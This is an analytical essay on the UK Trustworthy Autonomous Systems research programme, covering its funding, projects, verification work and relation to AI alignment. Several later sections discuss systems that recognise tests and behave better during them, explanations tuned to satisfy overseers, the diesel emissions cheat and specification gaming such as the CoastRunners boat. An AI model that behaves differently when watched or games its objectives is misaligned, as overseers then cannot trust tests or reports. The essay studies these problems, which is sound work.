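The Hub's stated aim was to make autonomous systems "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". Abeywickrama and colleagues call a system trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and limit harmful ones. People can gain or lose trust in a system even when the system itself hasn't changed.

Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, the computer scientist who directed the Hub, gave an example of a system that people were slow to trust. In Connected Places Catapult's interview *Meet the Academic building trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which appears to date from 2023, he said that passengers on London's driverless Docklands Light Railway feel very safe now but did not always feel safe at first. If the early trains were about as safe as the later ones, they deserved trust for some time before passengers gave it.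 The Uber car's operator, by contrast, trusted the car enough to stop watching the road, though it did not deserve that trust.

The two problems also need different remedies. Re-engineering the railway would have done little for nervous passengers, who needed experience of the trains or believable evidence about them. More confidence in the Uber car would have made matters worse. A funder would need to measure both trust and trustworthiness, because advertising could raise trust without improving a system, and the funder could also end up paying for excellent systems that nobody would use.

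There was some risk of aiming only to raise public confidence, which is a poor target because people can have too much of it. According to the University of Southampton, the business minister Nadhim Zahawi welcomed the Hub in 2020 as essential to increasing people's confidence, so that automated cars could become part of everyday life. Abeywickrama and colleagues were more careful than the minister, and wrote of robots that adjust a person's trust to an appropriate level, which will sometimes mean lowering it.

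This is also why the funders would not leave the work to engineers. An engineer can measure how often a car brakes in time, but engineering training is little help in finding out why a parent refuses to put a child in it, or who should pay when it crashes. UKRI's 2021 call distinguished moral, causal, civil and criminal responsibility, among other kinds, and these can fall on different people after the same accident. Luc Moreau, the Hub's deputy director, said in King's College London's *Building trust in Autonomous Systems* (2020) that people need to see what influences a system's decisions before they can trust it, and that a useful system has to take account of the human, ethical and social sides of what it does.

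The funders made multidisciplinary work a condition of funding. For the 2019 competition, UKRI expected multidisciplinary bids, which any discipline could lead, according to *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a notice from the drone industry's trade association, ARPAS-UK. UKRI held a public meeting that October partly to introduce possible partners to one another, so that bids would meet what its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2021) calls the programme's "multidisciplinary condition". The competition for the Nodes repeated the expectation, and My Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* adds that the funders wanted regulators and the public involved. By 2021 the call on responsibility invited subjects including law, philosophy, politics, psychology and sociology, and the judging criteria included how well a team had integrated its disciplines.

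The condition affected who could take part. A small group working only on the mathematics of how a very capable agent behaves, a typical alignment project at the time, would probably have scored badly under these rules however good its mathematics was. A group that only proved theorems about drones would probably have scored badly too.

Elizabeth Black, who directs STAI, makes a similar case for joining technical and social research, but defines "safe" and "trusted" a little differently. In *Reimagining AI Futures*, written after the arrival of ChatGPT, she uses "safe" to mean having formal, technical guarantees that a system will behave as intended and will not break its safety constraints. She uses "trusted" to mean that people have well-placed confidence in the system's decisions and effects. Her definition of "trusted" therefore includes part of trustworthiness, and the Uber operator's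 confidence would not count because it was not well placed.

Black's reason for wanting guarantees led STAI towards hybrids that combine the power of machine learning with the checkability of symbolic AI. Systems that learn from large amounts of data are usually opaque, so nobody can say how they reach a decision or verify what they will do. Symbolic AI makes both easier because it works from explicit rules and statements that people can read. The harms Black wants to prevent are mostly familiar, such as driverless cars being more likely to hit pedestrians with darker skin because the training data had too few of them. But she also lists aligning AI behaviour with human values among the centre's subjects. This is close to how the alignment field describes its work, although the values she names are fairness, safety, accountability and privacy, and she does not say how capable a system she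 has in mind.

### What Ramchurn, Black and Wooldridge have said about existential risk

In the 2023 interview, Ramchurn called himself an optimist about AI, with reservations. He worried that it had given some companies the power to exploit society, could take away jobs, and added to cyber security problems. He wanted a "long-term view of AI", by which he meant thinking carefully about how to deploy it so that the richest people would not be the first to benefit. In *Connecting UK Research to Responsible AI* (Ramchurn, April 2024), he gave an audience of technologists further reasons for concern: systems that fail without explanation or any means of redress, and decisions made so fast, from so much data, that people can hardly follow them. Some of these problems would matter a great deal with a more capable system. Neither source discusses human extinction or a permanent loss of control,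 but this does not show that he dismisses them.

Responsible AI UK, the successor programme that Ramchurn leads, published *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by Karanam, a researcher at University College London. The article reported on a survey of more than 4,000 people and answered its title's question with "our survey suggests not". The finding is about other researchers, and publishing it does not commit Ramchurn to any view.

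In her article, Black asks whether people who hand more and more tasks to AI might lose the ability to argue well or think critically, and she wants people to consider this before it is too late. This is a long-term worry, but a different one from the worry that an AI system will resist correction. *Reimagining AI Futures* does not discuss existential risk, so her opinion of that risk is unclear.

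Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who held one of the Turing AI Fellowships, told The Guardian in August 2023 that he lost sleep over the war in Ukraine, climate change and populist politics, but not over AI. Fox News' *Voters address concerns surrounding artificial intelligence* quotes an email in which he called existential concerns speculative. He said he did not discount them, but would need a plausible scenario to take them really seriously, and "it might be cleverer than us" was not enough.

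By December he sounded firmer. *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?* (Evans, 2023) quotes him as saying that nobody had ever given him a plausible scenario, and that anyone who looked at how ChatGPT works would see that it was not going to take over. He also thought the subject could "suck all the air out of the room" and leave no time for harms already happening. His example was a teenager who is too embarrassed to see a doctor, asks a chatbot instead and gets bad advice. He expected people to die because companies had released products without proper safeguards.

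He asked for the same thing in August and December, and the difference was mostly in tone. In February 2026 he gave a public lecture on the limits of current AI. The Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) announced that he would describe systems that cannot tell what is true, do not know the limits of their knowledge, and remain far from the old dream of intelligent machines. The announcement does not mention existential risk, but someone can think today's systems unreliable and still fear their successors, so it is not evidence of whether he had changed his mind.

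Wooldridge's argument from how ChatGPT works is reasonable as a claim about ChatGPT in 2023, but weaker as a claim about AI in general, because developers can extend a chatbot to do other things. *Managing AI Risks* (2023), which came out two months before the December interview, pointed out that developers had quickly adapted GPT-4, the model behind one version of ChatGPT, to browse the web, use other software, and design and carry out chemistry experiments. Wooldridge's request for a scenario is harder to dismiss, though alignment researchers would say that Bostrom had supplied one in *Superintelligence*. Neither 2023 interview records which step of that scenario Wooldridge finds implausible, so it is difficult to say what evidence would persuade him.

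### The alignment side's answer

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential safety, attributes the greatest risks to future systems that are more capable and general than present ones. Evidence about a driverless car is useful for studying those risks only if it comes from a method that does not depend on the car's limitations, and some standard methods do depend on them.

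Suppose the delivery company makes 3,000 test flights without a failure. If one flight in a thousand would normally fail, and each flight is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below one in a thousand, but only if the drone behaves in service as it did in the tests. Snow can make it behave differently by accident, and the company can respond by testing in snow. But if a system could recognise a test and had a reason to behave better during one, every test would be misleading, and 30,000 flights would be no more reassuring than 3,000.

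Human supervision has the same weakness. An alert operator could have stopped the Uber car because the car had no information about whether anyone was watching. Explanations might be an even weaker safeguard. Moreau and Black both want systems that can show people the reasons for a decision, which is plainly an improvement for loan applications. But a system that can predict which explanation will satisfy its overseers, and gains something by satisfying them, can become trusted in practice without being trustworthy in principle. The Hub's distinction describes this danger quite well, although it was drawn with cars and care in mind.

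Black's formal guarantees are less exposed to the objection. A proof does not rely on test runs, so a system's good behaviour during a test would not affect it. But by Black's own account, nobody can yet verify a large learned system this way.

Of the three, Wooldridge comes closest to replying to the alignment argument when he asks for a plausible scenario, but he addresses a different point. He doubts that a dangerous system of this kind is coming, whereas the alignment argument concerns which methods would still work if one did. In its 2021 call, UKRI described the programme as an essential step in making the technology less risky for society's "short and long-term benefit", but did not explain how work on present systems would produce the long-term benefit.

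## What the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme paid for

TAS paid for proofs about collisions, surveys of public trust, a triage robot for hospitals and a jazz quartet with three artificial players. Most of its projects studied one kind of machine and the people around it. A few addressed questions close to those in alignment research, though the teams used different terms.

### How UKRI divided the money

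TAS began in EPSRC's Big Ideas scheme and won its funding in 2019 in the second round of the Strategic Priorities Fund, which shared £497 million among nineteen programmes. Bidders complained that they had too little time. Technopolis, which evaluated the fund for UKRI, found that they tended to submit ideas they had already developed and that were "looking for a home". TAS seems to fit that description. The form gave bidders about a page to explain how a programme would serve the fund's aims, which left little room to argue for one kind of AI risk over another.

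UKRI opened the competition for the Hub first. It offered up to £11.7 million over up to four years, according to ARPAS-UK. Of this, £4 million was for "pump-priming", small grants that let researchers try out an idea (King's College London, *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*, 2022). The call for Nodes followed in December 2019, with up to £20.5 million for seven of them (University of Cambridge, *Trustworthy autonomous systems*, 2019).

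| Part of TAS | Budget in the call | Planned period |
|---|---|---|
| Hub, including £4m for starter projects | up to £11.7m | up to four years from June 2020 |
| Seven Nodes, of which UKRI funded six | up to £20.5m, about £3m each | about 42 months from October 2020 |
| Up to four grants on responsibility | up to £3m | 30 months from January 2022 |

The seventh Node was to study responsibility, but there was no Node on that subject among the winners UKRI announced in 2020, and UKRI did not explain why in the announcement. A few months later, it opened a separate call for smaller grants on responsibility, with a budget very close to what the Node would have received.

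That probably explains why the budgets in the table add up to £35.2 million, more than the £33.9 million UKRI had. At a seventh of £20.5 million each, the six Nodes would have cost about £17.6 million. Adding the Hub and the responsibility grants brings the total to £32.3 million, which leaves £1.6 million of UKRI's money for anything else. On these figures, the Nodes received a little over half the money. After setting aside funds for the starter projects, the Hub kept about £7.7 million for its own research, coordination and public engagement.

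These figures are budgets, not final accounts. *Selected projects*, a web page by Schneiders, a researcher who worked on the Hub, lists the Hub at £14.1 million. UKRI normally pays 80% of the full cost of a university's research, so £14.1 million could be the full cost of research funded by a slightly smaller grant, or the Hub could have received more money later.

Nearly everything the programme funded ended in 2024. The Hub held a closing exhibition in March, the responsibility grants were due to finish in June, and the Security Node published its final report in October.

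### What the Nodes studied

The Verifiability Node, led from Leicester, worked on proof and testing. The other five nodes covered broader subjects, and all of them mixed engineers with people from other disciplines.

The Resilience Node, led from York by the computer scientist Radu Calinescu, studied how a system should behave in situations nobody planned for. According to the University of York (2020), the node involved thirteen investigators and seven postdoctoral researchers at five universities, working in disciplines including law, mathematics, philosophy and psychology. They planned to study single systems first, then groups of systems that depend on one another. Their example was a patient moving from an emergency responder to a hospital and then to long-term care at home, with different machines involved at each stage.

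Calinescu wanted systems that could adapt to the unexpected and still respect people's social, legal and ethical norms. Mark Levine, a psychologist at Lancaster, said the team would have to identify the social and cultural rules a system must follow and write them as requirements. This task is a modest version of an alignment problem, because people rarely state such rules and often notice one only when somebody breaks it. The Node's approach assumed that a machine would follow the rules once engineers had specified them properly, whereas alignment researchers worry both about specifying the rules and about whether a machine would follow them.

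One of the Node's applications was a robot that helps people get dressed. At a TAS symposium in 2023, Calinescu and four colleagues presented strategies for making such a robot resilient and socially acceptable. A robot that stops whenever it is unsure may be safe in an engineer's sense, but it could leave someone partly dressed.

Calinescu also worked on DAISY, a robot for hospital emergency departments, which was funded from the Hub's starter money rather than the Node's budget. The University of York's *£300k awarded to new projects that will involve end-users to improve trust* (2022) reports almost £300,000 for DAISY and one other project. The robot was designed to measure a patient's vital signs and combine them with the patient's symptoms and medical history. Its developers hoped to shorten waiting times and reduce doctors' workload.

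Calinescu and a doctor from the York and Scarborough hospitals presented DAISY at the March 2024 exhibition. The TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the printed programme for that event, still describes less crowding as an aim and gives no trial results. A good trial would have to measure more than waiting times, because a triage robot scored on how quickly it moves patients through could have the same fault as the delivery software.

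The Functionality Node at Bristol, under Shane Windsor, studied systems whose functions change after people start using them. Much of the Bristol work concerned swarms, groups of fairly simple robots that together do what none could do alone. *Trustworthy Swarms*, which Windsor wrote with ten co-authors, is listed among the 2023 symposium papers in Researchr, an online bibliography. Two of those co-authors, Suet Lee and Sabine Hauert, also presented work on detecting faulty robots in a swarm. They tried to narrow the gap between simulated and real robots, because a fault detector that works in simulation may miss faults or report false ones in a real warehouse.

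This is robustness research. It only partly addresses Critch and Krueger's concern about many interacting AI systems, because a warehouse swarm usually has one owner with one purpose.

Helen Hastie of Heriot-Watt University led the Trust Node, which studied how people come to trust a robot and how to keep that trust at a suitable level. In 2023 she and six colleagues presented work on trust and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what somebody else believes or wants, when people and robots find their way together. One of those colleagues, Yiannis Demiris of Imperial College London, also ran a navigation experiment outside the laboratory to test trust in an assistive robot, and his group brought smart wheelchairs to the 2024 exhibition. The subject is related to alignment because a wheelchair that takes its user somewhere they don't want to go fails to do what the user intends, but the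 user can see the mistake at once and correct it.

The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *ECR Staff to lead Research Nodes* counts two Nodes as the centre's own. One was the Governance and Regulation Node, led by Subramanian Ramamoorthy at the University of Edinburgh. Its researchers worked on how to decide whether an autonomous system is fit for use, and on what regulators should do afterwards. Ramamoorthy and three co-authors combined simulation with explicit reasoning to anticipate accidents. Stuart Anderson, also at Edinburgh, and three others examined how Britain regulates medical devices that use machine learning. These devices are hard to regulate because an update can change how they behave after approval. Regulators would face the same problem with far more capable systems, and this work could help with it even if none of the programme's engineering applied to those systems.

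### The Security Node's findings

The Security Node (TAS-S), at Lancaster and Cranfield, gave the fullest account of its results. Its final report, TAS-S (2024), lists 34 people and 62 publications, which other researchers had cited 219 times by October 2024. The Node studied how to secure autonomous systems in places their makers do not control, against attacks on the machines, their communications and the people who use them.

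Its traffic psychologists, Anders af Wåhlberg and Lisa Dorn, studied electronic stability control, a form of automation that brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. It had been on the road for years, so there were plenty of crashes to count. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, they found estimates ranging from 38% to 77% fewer crashes, depending on the method. In a separate study of fatal crashes in the United States, they found that the rate was already falling before carmakers introduced the system and that the trend was weaker afterwards.

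These results suggest that a simple comparison of crashes before and after stability control was introduced could overstate its benefit by including an improvement that was happening anyway. They do not show that stability control is ineffective. If researchers can disagree by a factor of two about a device with one narrow job, estimates of how many lives driverless cars will save deserve a good deal of caution. Estimating the effects of a system that people use for thousands of different tasks would be even harder.

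Af Wåhlberg and Dorn also asked people how much they trusted automated systems. People who trusted regulators and manufacturers more tended to trust the systems more, and experience with such systems was also related to trust. These are correlations, and some people may simply give trusting answers to every question. Still, the results are consistent with people judging a machine partly by the organisations behind it. If they do, a scandal at a regulator could make the public trust a car less even if the car hasn't changed.

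Other members of the team held focus groups and arts workshops about automated road transport. Participants' reasons for distrust included too little testing, bad weather, hacking, malfunctions and job losses. Reliability engineers could address most of these. None was the fear that drew alignment researchers to their field, although that was unlikely to come up in a discussion about road transport.

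#### A proof tool for moving machines

The Node's computer scientists also worked on formal verification. Ovini Gunasekera and three colleagues extended the proof software for TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave. Amazon, Intel and Microsoft use TLA+, mostly for software that runs in distinct steps. A drone is harder to describe this way because its speed and position change continuously.

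A simple example (not one of the Node's) shows what the extension is for. Suppose a drone is flying straight at a wall d metres away, at v metres a second, and its brakes can reduce its speed by b metres a second every second. It will stop in time if

v² ≤ 2bd

With b = 5 and d = 10, the drone is safe at any speed up to 10 metres a second. To prove this, an engineer has to show that the condition v² ≤ 2bd stays true throughout the braking. While the drone brakes, v falls at the rate b and d falls at the rate v, so 2bd − v² changes at the rate −2bv + 2vb, which is zero. If the condition held when braking began, it therefore holds throughout. Since v² is never negative, d cannot be negative either, so the drone does not hit the wall.

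A condition of this kind is called an invariant. Checking one requires reasoning about products of real numbers, but the existing TLA+ software could automatically prove arithmetic statements only about whole numbers. The extended version passes statements about real numbers to another program, which tries to prove them. It still does not accept powers, though an engineer can write v² as v × v.

This is solid work that makes proofs about moving machines easier, but it assumes that the engineer already knows what to prove. The Node's researchers knew that most requirements are harder to state than "Do not hit the wall". In a survey of the subject, Andrew Sogokon and three colleagues wrote that without a specification it is difficult to judge whether a system is working as intended.

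#### Attackers, drones' intentions and human values

Most of the Node's work on machine learning assumed that the threat was a hostile human. In one project, vehicles trained a shared model without pooling their data, and the researchers designed a method to detect and remove participants that sent corrupted updates. It was more accurate than the defences they compared it with. In another, they devised attacks that hid people from systems trained to detect them. Alignment researchers use some of the same techniques, such as adversarial training, but they also have to consider that the trained system itself may be the threat, which the Node's account of security did not cover.

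Two lines of work came closer to alignment. In one, Weisi Guo's group at Cranfield combined machine learning with the physics of flight to infer what an unknown drone was doing from how it moved, and reported a 48% improvement in performance over traditional methods. Inverse reinforcement learning, one of Leech's examples of academic work that had helped alignment, also infers purpose from behaviour. But Guo's group wanted to recognise suspicious drones, not to teach a machine what people want. Any attempt to disguise a flight would come from an unfriendly pilot, since a drone of this kind has no plans of its own.

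The other line of work began when the team found that people's concerns about trust and security were hard to express as numbers in a program written in advance, a problem familiar to alignment researchers. The team turned to large language models as a way for a vehicle to take account of social and ethical values, and built an online demonstration that used a model to apply ethical reasoning to basic transport decisions. This work overlaps with alignment research in subject, probably more clearly than anything else the five Nodes did. It came in the programme's last year or so, and the demonstration does not establish that the system would follow those values in situations its designers had not considered.

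### Four grants on responsibility

In its 2021 call, UKRI offered grants of £400,000 to £700,000. It wanted methods for designing autonomous systems so that people could trace responsibility for the systems' decisions and failures, and told applicants not to propose general work on responsible innovation. Responsible AI UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI* confirms that four teams received grants.

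The Oxford engineer Lars Kunze led *Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, or RAILS, with colleagues at Leeds, York and University College London. (The Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project* describes it as one of three projects, perhaps because the fourth award came later.) Kunze's team asked what happens when a system stays in use for years while its surroundings change and it keeps learning. They planned to produce an assurance case for systems that learn after release, which is difficult because ordinary assurance relies on evidence about the system as it was when tested. Alignment researchers have a similar concern about systems that acquire new goals or abilities, but RAILS had partners from the driverless-car industry and focused on responsibility and safe operation.

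At Edinburgh, the philosopher Shannon Vallor received just over £559,000 for *Making Systems Answer*, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*. When a machine makes a harmful decision, it can be hard to find anyone who knew enough and had enough control to be fairly blamed, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. Vallor's team wanted to narrow this gap through dialogue, by designing systems that are more answerable to the people who rely on them. Like other explanations, a system's answers would be a weak safeguard if it could give convincing false ones.

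Ibrahim Habli led the third project, *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, at the University of York. The investigators included computer scientists, philosophers and a lawyer, according to the university's *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities*. They planned a "responsibility assurance case", in which an organisation sets out evidence that it has allocated responsibility completely and can defend the allocation. Habli and two other investigators also helped write a paper on the Uber crash in Arizona.

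The fourth project, *Computational Agent Responsibility*, brought together the universities of Manchester and Leeds. Its researchers thought that labelling actions right or wrong was too crude for machines that make complex decisions. They wanted an account of responsibility that philosophers could justify, engineers could build and somebody could verify (University of Manchester, *Computational Agent Responsibility*). The University of Leeds' *Computational Agent Responsibility* lists £284,918 for the project, which ran until June 2024. It was the most direct attempt of the four to build an ethical idea into the machine, while the other three mostly dealt with the people and organisations around it.

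Critch gave accountability and interpretability the joint highest scores, so on that basis these grants may have been among the most useful parts of the programme for preventing a catastrophe. They were also among the cheapest, with a combined budget for all four of about 9% of the TAS money. UKRI added them only after the original competition had failed to produce a Node.

### The 2024 showcase

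Researchers presented their work at 26 booths during the TAS Hub's closing exhibition in London on 5 and 6 March 2024. The Hub gave each booth a title and most a one-line description. Sorting the booths by main subject gives a rough picture of what the programme produced.

| Main subject | Booths | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Art, music and culture | 5 | Jazz quartet, artists in residence |
| Responsibility and regulation | 5 | Accountability in healthcare and transport |
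| Health, disability and education | 4 | DAISY, a robot for children with autism |
| Robots, swarms and people working with them | 4 | Robot grippers, a translating robot |
| Proof and testing | 2 | Verified autonomy, driving scenarios |
| Security | 2 | Security of future transport |
| Farming and forests | 2 | Soil monitoring, tree diseases |
| Training and research practice | 2 | Skills programme |

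Only two booths were mainly about proof or testing. One presented a framework for verifying complex autonomous systems quickly, and the other let people use dialogue to set up scenarios for testing a driverless car in simulation. Eleven were about users or the arts: the five on art and culture, the four on health, disability and education, the translating robot, and an interface meant to reduce swarm operators' workload.

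No booth title or description mentions alignment or general AI, and neither do the titles of the talks and panels, even though ChatGPT had by then been public for more than a year and newspapers regularly covered existential risk. The final panel was about future challenges for trustworthy autonomous systems, and its members came from driverless cars, defence, swarm robotics and two institutes that study the effects of technology on society. The speakers may well have discussed more capable AI, but the organisers did not give it a separate session.

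The number of booths is a poor measure of spending. The Security Node, with a budget of about £3 million, had one booth for its technical research, the same number as a single musical performance. Two booths presented the same accountability project in different settings. Proofs are hard to exhibit and visitors enjoy a robot that plays folk music, so the arts probably had a larger share of the exhibition than of the budget, and formal verification a smaller one. The Verifiability Node alone would have received almost 9% of the TAS money, and the Security Node and the Manchester–Leeds project also worked on verification. Someone else might classify several of the booths differently, especially those on care robots, which involve engineering as well as users.

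The symposium papers are a partial check, since a paper doesn't have to be entertaining to be accepted. Researchr lists 57 from 2023. One has a form of "verify" in its title, and none has "alignment". Their subjects range from pedestrians and robotic surgery to an artist-led project on autonomous systems for cats. Some authors came from outside the programme, and people who prove theorems usually publish at more specialised conferences, so the list has a similar bias. Still, both sources suggest that TAS was mainly a programme about people and machines together, with proof as one speciality.

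### What the official evaluation measured

Technopolis published its final evaluation of the Strategic Priorities Fund in April 2026. The evaluation includes detailed case studies of eight programmes but not of TAS, so most of its figures cover the whole fund, of which TAS received about 4%.

By December 2025 the fund's research-council grants had produced 7,077 publications. The fund's papers scored 1.65 on a citation measure that adjusts for subject, compared with 1.34 for British papers generally and 1.53 for all UKRI-funded papers. The same researchers had already scored 1.59 before they joined the fund, so most of their lead over other British researchers reflects whom the fund chose rather than the effect of its funding.

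Much the same is true of mixing disciplines, one of the fund's main purposes. Technopolis measured how varied the co-authors' backgrounds were, with 1 as the world average. The fund's papers scored 1.35, compared with 1.10 for UKRI papers generally, but these researchers' earlier papers had scored about 1.33. The fund seems to have found people who already worked across disciplines and paid them to continue. Habli's responsibility project at York scored 3.3 times the world average on a related measure for research teams. That score is based on the team members' earlier publications, so it does not measure the quality of their work together.

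The fund's clearest advantage was in policy. Its grants that began between 2019 and 2022 had 1.78 reported influences on policy or practice per £1 million, compared with 0.64 for other UKRI grants. Researchers report these influences themselves, and some advantage was to be expected because the fund had chosen programmes partly for their links with government.

None of these measures shows whether TAS made any autonomous system more reliable, or whether people's trust in such systems became better placed. Technopolis found only four programme-level estimates of value for money in the whole fund, none for TAS. By then UKRI had already paid for the successor programme, Responsible AI UK, which had a budget of £31 million according to The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop ‘trustworthy’ AI*.

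Technopolis reports one use of TAS's own work in government policy. The Department for Transport drew on information from the Hub for its 2025 Transport AI Action Plan, which encourages transport companies to adopt AI and explains how the department intends to work with it. Technopolis does not say which of the programme's findings the department used.

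## Whether verification and specification research addresses the alignment problem

Formal verification is the part of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme least vulnerable to alignment researchers' doubts about testing. Researchers at six universities worked on the programme's Verifiability Node, which began in November 2020. They used the term "beneficiality" for something close to alignment.

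### How the Verifiability Node checked a system

The Node's teams shared several case studies, including a drone that fights fires and a robot arm that helps people dress. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, describe a mixture of logical specification, proof, testing, simulation and monitoring. Applied to the drone, with simplified details and invented numbers, it works roughly like this:

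1. The engineers model the drone and its surroundings. Suppose its decision-making software distinguishes four places (base, on the way out, over the fire, on the way back), ten battery levels, a full or empty water tank, and whether the camera reports a person below. That makes 4 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 160 situations. The engineers also write down their assumptions, such as winds below 40 kilometres an hour.
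2. They state the properties they want. One might be G (person reported → no water released), where G again means "at every moment".
3. They prove what they can and test the rest. A program can check all 160 situations, so the engineers can prove the water rule for the decision-making software. The neural network that finds people in the camera's pictures is much harder. Even a grey picture 100 pixels square, with 256 shades, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, and nobody has a formula for which of them show a person. The engineers therefore test the network on sample pictures and in simulated smoke.
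4. They monitor the drone in flight. A separate program checks whether the wind and other conditions still match the assumptions, and sends the drone home if they don't.

Suppose the tests show that the network misses one person in 200. The proof guarantees that the drone never drops water on somebody the camera has reported, but the drone could still soak about one in 200 people in its target area. A better camera would lower that figure, but a better proof about the decision-making software would not.

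This is one reason to combine methods. Mousavi and colleagues give another, which is that machines make decisions in different ways, so no single technique suits them all. Programmers write an automatic system's decisions in advance, an adaptive system bases its decisions on feedback from its surroundings, and a fully autonomous system decides based on its own goals.

The Node's researchers ultimately wanted a "verified autonomy store", something like an app store in which every component comes with its models, its properties and the evidence that it has them. The store would recheck a component after each update. By 2022 they had designed languages for stating properties and for describing where a robot can work, built a general framework for run-time monitoring, and verified some rules for autonomous vehicles at road junctions. The plan also covered deep learning, but none of the results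 they highlighted was a proof about a large neural network.

### Reliability and beneficiality

Mousavi and colleagues wrote that the trustworthiness of an ordinary machine mostly comes down to reliability. Users of a machine that makes its own decisions also want to know that it makes them for the users' benefit. This property, beneficiality, concerns "not just what a system does, but why it does it". Mousavi and colleagues gave the example of the robot in the film *The Terminator*, which nobody would want to be reliable. Engineers should therefore establish that a machine is beneficial before they make it dependable.

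Alignment researchers argue that a misaligned system becomes worse as it becomes more competent. In a mild case, delivery software raises its score by avoiding streets where people complain, and it serves fewer of those streets as it gets better at raising its score.

The resemblance arose because the Node's researchers took the term from *Trustworthy AI*, a chapter by Chatila, Dignum and colleagues (2021). Its seven authors included Michael Fisher, a Manchester computer scientist who belonged to the Node, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that engineers should build machines to benefit people instead of giving them fixed objectives. One sentence of the chapter's abstract describes the alignment problem: the objectives that learning systems optimise "are not guaranteed to align with the values that motivated their definition". It is unclear how much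 of the chapter Russell wrote, and Fisher may not have shared his fear of very capable machines. Still, this is the clearest case in TAS-funded work of an idea that came at least partly from a leading alignment researcher.

Fisher and his Manchester colleague Louise Dennis had a method for proving claims about why a machine acts. They build the part that makes decisions as a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Suppose two firefighting drones leave the same fire at the same moment, one because its battery is low and the other because somebody gave it the goal of keeping its lenses clean. A test that only records their flights cannot distinguish them, but a program that checks the rule G (leaving → believes battery low) can, because the belief is an entry in the drone's memory that the checker can read.

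Fisher and Dennis's method needs symbolic AI because a large neural network has no entry labelled "believes battery low", and researchers cannot yet reliably extract one. STAI favoured symbolic AI for the same reason. The method also takes the goals as given. If the delivery company had written its faulty score into such a program, the checker would confirm that the software neglected some streets because of the goal its designers had specified.

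#### Catching software that recognises a test

The Node's researchers also worked on products that cheat, citing systems that polluted more than the law allowed without users being able to see it. The best-known example is the diesel car whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the engine cleanly only during the tests.

An ordinary specification judges one run at a time, and the run in the laboratory looks fine. The remedy is to compare runs. If two drives are nearly the same, the emissions should be nearly the same:

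if difference between drives ≤ a, then difference between emissions ≤ b

An examiner can repeat the official test a few kilometres an hour faster. If the emissions jump, the software probably behaves differently during the official test.

Alignment researchers worry about the same pattern, and this technique is probably the closest thing in TAS to a way of detecting it. It has two weaknesses for their purposes. The examiner has to know which situations a system ought to treat alike, which is easy for speeds and exhaust gases but hard for conversations with a chatbot. A very capable system might also recognise the slightly altered test, whereas the diesel software was written to respond to a fairly narrow pattern.

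### Ten problems in writing a specification

Every method in the drone example relies on somebody having stated the right property. At their 2021 workshop, TAS researchers drew up a list of ten open problems, which Abeywickrama and colleagues published:

1. How to specify human behaviour, including the groups people feel they belong to, which affect how readily they cooperate in an emergency.
2. How to specify a system that adapts to one person. A powered mobility device for a disabled child has to change the help it gives as the child's skills develop.
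3. What standards to apply when a system's functions change in use. None of the drone standards they examined covered the learning systems then under development.
4. How to write specifications that people and tools can check.
5. How to specify security as a social matter, given that it depends partly on what the public believes.
6. How to establish the real intent behind a requirement.
7. How to make explanations part of a design from the start.
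8. How to revise a specification when the system, its surroundings or people's trust changes.
9. How to deal with incomplete specifications.
10. How to balance competing demands. In a crowded market square, the safest driverless car waits until nobody is in the way and may never move.

An alignment researcher would recognise several of these, especially the sixth. The requirement for a medical system may be only to "match what the expert does", which leaves the designer to hope that the expert's behaviour captures what patients need. Fairness has several conflicting definitions, so no system can satisfy them all. Both difficulties also arise when teaching a more capable system what people want.

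Abeywickrama and colleagues listed questions for later research and deliberately left open how to turn the answers into formulas. Their list is therefore evidence that the two groups faced some of the same problems, but not that TAS had solved any of them.

### A warehouse robot and a racing boat

The ninth problem came with an example that Jan Oliver Ringert, one of the co-authors, had studied earlier with Shahar Maoz. An engineer specifies that a warehouse robot must never hit a wall, and gives the specification to a synthesiser, a program that tries to construct a controller guaranteed to satisfy it. The synthesiser treats the task as a game against the worst possible surroundings. The specification does not state that walls stay still, so in the worst case a wall moves and hits the robot, and the synthesiser reports that no controller can satisfy the specification.

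The engineer then adds the missing assumption:

G (walls do not move) → G (robot does not hit a wall)

A controller now exists. The engineer had left out the fact that walls do not move because no human warehouse worker would need to be told it.

A standard example of what alignment researchers call specification gaming involves a different kind of omission. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They wanted the boat to finish the race and assumed that points were a good measure of this. Instead, the system steered in circles in a lagoon, hitting three targets that kept reappearing. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

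In both cases the specification left out something too obvious to mention. The omission made the warehouse specification impossible to satisfy, and the synthesiser's report showed that something was missing before anybody had built a robot. The boat's specification was too easy to satisfy, and the high score looked like success unless someone watched the boat. Engineers get no warning when a specification is too easy, and the danger grows as systems get better at finding unusual ways to satisfy it.

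The difference is smaller than it looks, because the repaired warehouse formula also has a loophole. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. A robot strong enough to push a wall over can satisfy the whole formula by ramming one, because moving the wall makes the assumption false. A synthesiser that searches only for a way to make the formula true could produce such a robot without learning anything, so specification gaming doesn't require a learning system. The TAS researchers knew from the COVID-19 X-ray software that learning systems did it too.

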